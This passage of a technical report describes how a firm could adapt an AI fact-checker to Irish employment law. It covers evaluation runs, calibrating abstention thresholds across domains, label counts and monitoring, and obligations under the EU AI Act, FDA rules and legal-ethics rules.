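In an invented example, the checker gets 50 per cent of claims right from the claim alone, 62 per cent with retrieved passages and 85 per cent with gold evidence. The 23-point gap between the last two runs comes from search, so the firm should work on the corpus and the retriever. If gold evidence had raised the score only to 65 per cent, the verifier or the labels would be the more likely problem. A high score from the claim alone would mean that the verifier had memorised the law or that the claims' wording revealed the answers.

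Builders are most tempted to skip the run without evidence, but they need it to find out whether a pipeline does better than a model that reads only the claims. Both complete pipelines that Usmanova and colleagues tested on ClimateCheck did worse than such a model.

When a pipeline does worse in a new field, more than one component may be at fault. *Fact Checking Beyond Training Set* reports that a retriever and a verifier each did worse when trained on political claims and tested on a miscellaneous collection, or the reverse. The verifier did worse even when it received all the right documents.

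### Setting the abstention threshold

Under *selective prediction*, a system gives a verdict only when its confidence is above a chosen level. Two numbers describe its performance: its coverage (the share of claims it answers) and the share of those answers that are right. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) reports a checker that answered 93.7 per cent of the claims in its benchmark and got 97.8 per cent of those right, so it gave a correct verdict on about 92 per cent of all the claims.

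An abstention threshold carries over well to more data of the same kind. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), thresholds were set on half of a dataset to produce a chosen abstention rate, and the rate on the other half was within 1.2 points on average. The test did not measure how often the model's remaining answers were right.

A change of field is harder, partly because models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar material. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a model on questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on a mixture of those and questions from another source. When the model's own probabilities determined which questions it answered, it could answer only 48 per cent of them while keeping 80 per cent of its answers right. They then trained a separate classifier to predict the model's mistakes, using Wikipedia questions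 and some from a third source, and the share it could answer rose to 56 per cent. A perfect predictor of mistakes would have raised it to 75 per cent. The model is old, but the result suggests that the Irish firm could improve its confidence scores with labelled claims from another area of law.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured how many local examples a threshold needs. They set thresholds meant to keep errors below 10 per cent on one set of multiple-choice questions, then applied them to another set. The transferred thresholds were so strict that two of the three models answered nothing. The table shows the share of questions that the third, Llama 3.1 8B, answered.

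| Labelled local examples | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from local examples only | 0% | 28% | 56% | 68% | 70% |
| Borrowed threshold | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Threshold from both sets together | 33% | 34% | 36% | 39% | 42% |

With a local threshold set on 25 labelled examples, the pipeline answered nothing, because even a perfect score on 25 examples is too little evidence that the error rate is below 10 per cent. Showing that takes at least 29 examples, all correct. Beyond 250 examples, more labels added little coverage.

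A borrowed threshold can also be too lenient. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that choose from a list of options, again with a 10 per cent limit on errors. It ran each model three times in each of nine altered settings, including new subjects and reworded options. With thresholds based on the probability a model gave its top choice, errors exceeded the limit in 15 of the 27 tests for the smaller model and 5 for the larger. A learned confidence score that also took account of the number of options reduced these figures to 5 and 3. On bank customers' requests and financial tweets, the smaller model was wrong in 30 to 60 per cent of the cases where it was most confident, so no threshold could make its answers reliable there.

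Some confidence measures stay better calibrated. The one presented in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) had an average calibration error of 0.08 when the language of the questions changed, compared with 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities, but the measure's statistical guarantee no longer applied after the change. None of these experiments moved a fact-checker from medicine to law, but together they give good reason to set the threshold using claims from the new field.

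The Irish firm could do this with 250 labelled claims that it keeps out of the final test. It wants fewer than 5 per cent of verdicts to be wrong, and chooses three confidence levels in advance. It tries the strictest first and stops at the first level that fails, because trying many levels and keeping the best would make it more likely to choose one that passed by luck. The results below are invented.

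| Confidence above | Verdicts | Wrong | Verdicts needed for that many errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 70 | 0 | 59 | Passes |
| 0.90 | 130 | 2 | 124 | Passes |
| 0.80 | 180 | 6 | 234 | Fails |

The firm sets the threshold at 0.90 and gets verdicts on 52 per cent of claims. It will therefore need about 575 further claims to obtain the 299 verdicts for the test of serious errors. It can also use this sample to estimate overall accuracy to within about 3 percentage points.

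The threshold is reliable only while the mix of claims stays roughly the same. Salem and colleagues set one using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half were hard. For one model, errors exceeded the limit in 47 per cent of trials, compared with about 11 per cent when the mix didn't change. Using a separate threshold for each level of difficulty reduced this to zero. The firm might set one threshold for claims about statutes and another for claims about case law, but each group would need enough labels of its own.

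### From full review to spot checks

For the first few months, a solicitor should check every claim as before and record a judgement before seeing the checker's verdict. People who see a verdict first may accept it too readily, which would make their judgements useless as test labels. The firm should also expect false alarms, which were common when the Med-V1 team checked clinical guidelines.

If the results match the test, the firm can move to spot checks. It should rerun a fixed set of claims whenever it changes the corpus, the prompt or the model. Verdicts can change even when the system appears unchanged. Forcha and colleagues got identical verdicts after each server restart, but a server that had been running for a long time gave different verdicts on 5 of the 141 claims.

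Only the claims on which the new and old versions of a pipeline differ help to show which is better. Suppose the new version corrects 14 of the old one's mistakes and makes 6 new ones. If the two were equally good, a split at least that favourable to the new version would occur about 6 per cent of the time. Saeed and colleagues accept an update when this probability is below 10 per cent and accuracy on earlier material falls by no more than 5 points. A law firm should also read each new serious error before accepting the update.

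The claims may change even if the software doesn't, for instance if a wave of redundancies brings in different questions. Saeed and colleagues found that monitoring a model's confidence almost never revealed a change in how often each answer was the correct one. Comparing the mix of its last 50 answers with the usual mix revealed 95 to 99 per cent of large changes, after about 36 answers, but raised a false alarm in 6 to 10 per cent of unchanged runs. The firm could do the same by counting how often the checker returns "refuted", which requires no labels.

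After an alarm, the firm should return to full review, because switching to a stricter threshold may not be enough. Saeed and colleagues tested such a switch on exam questions from many subjects. The larger model's errors exceeded the limit in every run without the switch and in 84 per cent of runs with it.

### What regulators and professional bodies require

Under the EU's AI Act, the duties depend mainly on what a system is for. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists assisting judicial authorities and alternative dispute resolution among the Act's high-risk uses. The Commission's *Employment* adds recruitment and decisions that affect the terms of people's work.

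The same checker could therefore fall under different rules depending on who uses it. A solicitor who checks a letter of advice is probably outside both categories. An adjudicator at Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission who used it to decide a complaint would probably be inside the first, and an employer who used it to decide whom to dismiss might be inside the second. According to datenrecht.ch's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*, keeping a person in charge doesn't by itself change the classification. However, the Act has exceptions for systems that don't materially influence a decision.

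CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that repurposing can move a system into the high-risk category. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, whoever changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of its provider. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The firm should therefore read the medical checker's terms before it considers selling the new version to a tribunal.

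The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the high-risk rules for these uses to 2 December 2027. Firms have little detailed guidance on how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

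A company that moves a checker into medicine, or from one medical use to another, has to consider the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which don't apply to an employment-law checker. American law exempts some software that supports health professionals' decisions from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. A checker that shows doctors the passages behind its verdicts might qualify, but one for patients wouldn't, because the exemption covers only software for professionals. If a checker is a regulated device, a major change in its intended use normally requires a new submission. The FDA can approve some planned updates in advance, but under its guidance these should stay within the device's intended use.

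Lawyers remain responsible for what they send out, whatever software they use. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of an AI tool's limits, must protect clients' confidential information and must check the tool's output as thoroughly as the task requires. It accepts that a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of documents may not need to review every result by hand, so a firm has good reason to keep records of its tests. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London held that lawyers who use AI for research have a duty to check the results against authoritative sources. That ruling doesn't bind Irish courts, but an Irish solicitor would be unwise to ignore it. The solicitor should still read the cited provision when the system returns a verdict of "supported".

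### Does this price out small fields?

This process may be too expensive for small fields. The Irish firm needs 250 labelled claims to set its threshold and another 575 to test for serious errors. At ten minutes a label and $100 an hour, the 825 labels would cost about $13,750, or $30,500 with a second expert and a third to settle disagreements. A checker for maritime salvage law needs as many labels as one for employment law, but far fewer lawyers are qualified to provide them.

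Regulation may add to the burden. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly bought time. Philip Haynes points out in *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the European research project ALFIE, that the Omnibus also simplifies obligations for smaller organisations. For a tool that only solicitors use on their own letters, most of the cost comes from the statistics anyway.

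Builders can avoid some of the labelling. The confidence measure that Stammbach and colleagues tested helps builders choose a corpus without using any labels. The adaptation methods in *Fact Checking Beyond Training Set* need only unlabelled claims and documents from the new field. Builders still need labelled test claims to check whether the adaptation worked.

Developers in a small field can also accept a weaker guarantee. Fifty-nine verdicts without a serious error show that the rate of such errors is below 5 per cent. That limit is too high for a public website but may be acceptable while a solicitor still reads every letter. These reviews also supply more labels at little extra cost, since the solicitors would have checked those claims anyway. Several firms could pool their test claims after removing clients' details.

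The full procedure won't help every field. If maritime salvage lawyers produce 300 checkable claims a year, it would use up almost three years of claims, and they would do better to keep checking by hand.
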